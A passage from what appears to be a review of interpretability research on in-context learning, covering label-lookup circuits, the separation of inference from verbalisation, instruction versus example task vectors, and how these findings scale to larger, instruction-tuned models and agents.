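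Gao and Gao connect this change to the heads that restrain *P*, whose summed effect rises along with the exchanged margin at each step up in model size. But the summed effect of the readers also rises at each step, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats. Four models are too few to show which increase matters more, and the comparison is correlational. A stronger test would weaken the restraining heads in the largest model until their effect matched that in the smallest, and check whether the model went back to following the labels' meanings.

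The split might also help explain why Kossen and colleagues found that confidence in reversed labels levelled off below confidence in ordinary ones. If *R* stops growing after enough examples and *P* stays the same, the two margins will settle 2*P* apart. Gao and Gao used only twelve examples, so their results don't test this.

### Working out an answer before naming it

In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) propose that a model first works out an answer in a form that does not depend on the label words (inference), and that later layers then turn this answer into one of the labels in the prompt (verbalisation). Under this proposal, a model can use extra heads for word labels without solving a different problem whenever its labels change.

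Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one run, the examples used the labels *true* and *false*, and the model answered *true*. A second run used *cat* and *dog*, respectively, for the same two classes, with a different query, and the model answered *dog*. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the first run and patched it into the second, one layer at a time. If the patched vector held an answer independent of the labels, the second run should output *cat*, which never appeared in the first run.

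In Gemma-7B, patching at layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output as *dog*. At layers 18 to 20, the output changed to the predicted label at least 70 per cent of the time for nearly all label pairs. At later layers, the output was increasingly *true*, which suggests that the vector already held the first run's label. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and on datasets of film reviews and news topics.

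The patched vector might have held only a description of the query, leaving later layers to solve the task themselves. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the first run examples of a different task with the same inputs and labels, and kept the original task's examples in the second run. If later layers were solving the task themselves, the output would have followed the original task. In all but one setting, the output followed the first run's task well over half the time, at layers where verbalisation could still take place. Tao and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because the size of the effect and the layer where it peaked varied between tasks.

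These results fit Gao and Gao's circuit fairly well. The label-independent answer could be the query code, and verbalisation could be the readers' lookup. If so, a patched representation of a complaint would produce *negative* in one prompt and *bar* in another. Most of the extra heads that Gao and Gao found for word labels in Qwen3-4B were in the layers that read and output labels, as we would expect. In Llama-3.2-3B, though, the extra heads were in earlier layers that also write the class into the label tokens. Neither team tested the two accounts together.

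Tao and colleagues mainly used settings in which the model's accuracy was above 70 per cent. Their results therefore show that inference can stay the same when a model answers accurately with new labels, but they do little to explain why some labels make it fail. In those cases, inference may have changed, or the model may have inferred the right answer but failed to map it to the correct label.

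### Instructions in place of examples

A user can also specify a task by describing it. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" should lead to the same answers as a list of countries and their capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to test whether the two kinds of prompt also produce the same internal representation.

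Todd and colleagues chose heads by shuffling the examples' labels and testing whether each head's average output could restore the answer. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text that did not describe the task: random tokens with about the same probability as the instruction, passages of natural text, or instructions for other tasks. The heads that best restored the answer supplied an *instruction vector*. The main experiments used 50 datasets and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

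In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. The attention heads that supplied the vector were mostly different from those selected using prompts with examples. The top-20 lists for the two kinds of prompt shared seven heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas two random lists would share fewer than one on average. The choice of replacement text and the length of the instructions had little effect on which heads were selected.

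Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, selecting heads with one kind of prompt and recording activations with the other. These worked less well than ordinary vectors. Recording example activations from the instruction heads generally worked better than recording instruction activations from the example heads. The researchers infer that the instruction heads also play a minor role when the model learns from examples, while the example heads are less useful for following instructions.

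Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone, which might explain why prompts often work better with both a description and examples. But in some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention rather than additional information.

The method could also have missed a representation that the two kinds of prompt share, because it selects only heads with large individual effects, and the effects of instructions were spread more widely across heads. Davidson and colleagues left out several classification tasks because a short instruction may not make the form of the answer clear. Their results therefore do not show whether an instruction to label complaints *bar* would use the same lookup as the parcel prompt.

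A monitor that identifies a task by the function vector that examples of it produce may fail when a user describes the task instead of giving examples. Its developers would need to test it on both kinds of prompt.

### False explanations and limited ones

An explanation is false if it fails on prompts it was supposed to cover, but it may still be right for those prompts if it fails only on others. Opiełka and colleagues' results refute the claim that a function vector represents a relation independently of format, but not Todd and colleagues' evidence that certain heads help cause the answer, since patching between formats selected some of those heads again. Similarly, the heads that Gao and Gao found with arbitrary labels can carry out the lookup for those labels, but they are not sufficient for word labels.

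This distinction is risky because a researcher can save almost any explanation by narrowing its range after each failure. A narrower explanation is more convincing if there is a reason it stops applying where it does. Gao and Gao offer a possible reason why meaningful words involve more heads, but they cannot yet explain why their attention formula fails on longer prompts. The narrower explanation should also predict something new. For example, if a function vector represents "antonym in multiple-choice form", it should make the punctuation and letters of multiple-choice answers more likely in other prompts. The rise in the opening bracket's probability is consistent with this.

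Researchers can also state the range an explanation should cover before they test it. Gao and Gao listed features they expected in any transformer that performs the labelling task, and wrote that they would consider their account falsified if another model lacked them. One is the attention sink, but the softmax makes some such position unavoidable, so finding one in a new model is weak support. Features that training could have arranged differently are better tests. One such feature is the link from the heads that detect repeated labels to the model's answer, which did not replicate clearly in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

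### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Behavioural studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are less sensitive to their prompts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but still sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites one in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133). *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews evidence that models are generally more robust when they are larger or when the prompt includes examples, but that even strong models can do much worse on the least favourable wording.

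Researchers have tested single-vector explanations more widely than the other internal explanations. The studies of Todd and colleagues' function vectors, of the separation of inference from verbalisation, and of the differences between function and concept vectors all include models with about 70 billion parameters. Function vectors were not more independent of prompt format in larger models. In both models of about 70 billion parameters, function vectors from French prompts substantially raised the probability of French translations, while the effect was negligible in the smaller models.

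The evidence for Gao and Gao's more detailed circuit covers only models up to 8 billion parameters. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which both have 36 layers, have their five strongest reader heads and five strongest brake heads at the same positions. If this holds more widely, researchers could use one model to decide where to look in another. Gao and Gao do not know whether the match comes from how the developers initialised the models, the order of the training data, or the task itself.

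Most deployed models have had instruction tuning and other post-training. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, removing the 189 heads identified in the base model lowered the margin by 0.61 nats with symbol labels and 1.00 with rare words. Removing every head at the final position lowered it by almost exactly the same amounts. With meaningful labels, *R* and *P* were both more than 2.5 times as large as in the base model. Their ratio barely changed, so the examples and the meanings of the labels still influenced the tuned model almost equally.

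Post-training seems to matter more for instructions than for examples. Davidson and colleagues extracted vectors at successive stages of OLMo-2 7B's training. Vectors from examples worked at every stage. Instruction vectors worked less well in the base model and improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. In several other models, an instruction vector from the post-trained version could also steer the base version. Together with Gao and Gao's result, this suggests that post-training leaves much of the mechanism for using examples unchanged and improves the model's ability to form a task representation from instructions. The evidence comes from a few models with at most 8 billion parameters.

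### Conversations, written reasoning and agents

Almost all of these experiments use short prompts with clearly marked examples, a single query, and an answer of one or a few words. Gao and Gao exclude instruction following, long-form tasks and problems with many classes from their account. Davidson and colleagues point out that a prompt may also present a task in a disguised or adversarial form, or convey it through the role it gives the model. Tao and colleagues say their findings may not hold for closed models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token.

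In a long conversation, relevant examples may be far apart and surrounded by other text. A direct test would keep the examples and the query fixed, add unrelated turns between them, and measure whether ablating the same readers still lowers the margin. It would also need to vary the number of examples, because the readers' attention is hard to predict in longer prompts.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the examples can also affect the answer through that text. Each word the model writes becomes part of its context, so an intervention at the end of the prompt could change an early step and, through it, everything that follows. Researchers could separate this effect from a direct one by keeping the written steps fixed while altering the attention heads. If the final answer still changes, the heads affect it directly, not only through the text.

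An agent's outputs include actions that determine its next input, and there may be no single correct token from which to compute a margin. Researchers could still study one decision at a time, such as whether the agent calls a search tool or edits a file, while holding the preceding record fixed. That would show whether the examples affect the decision through the heads already identified, but not how small changes in many decisions add up over a whole task.
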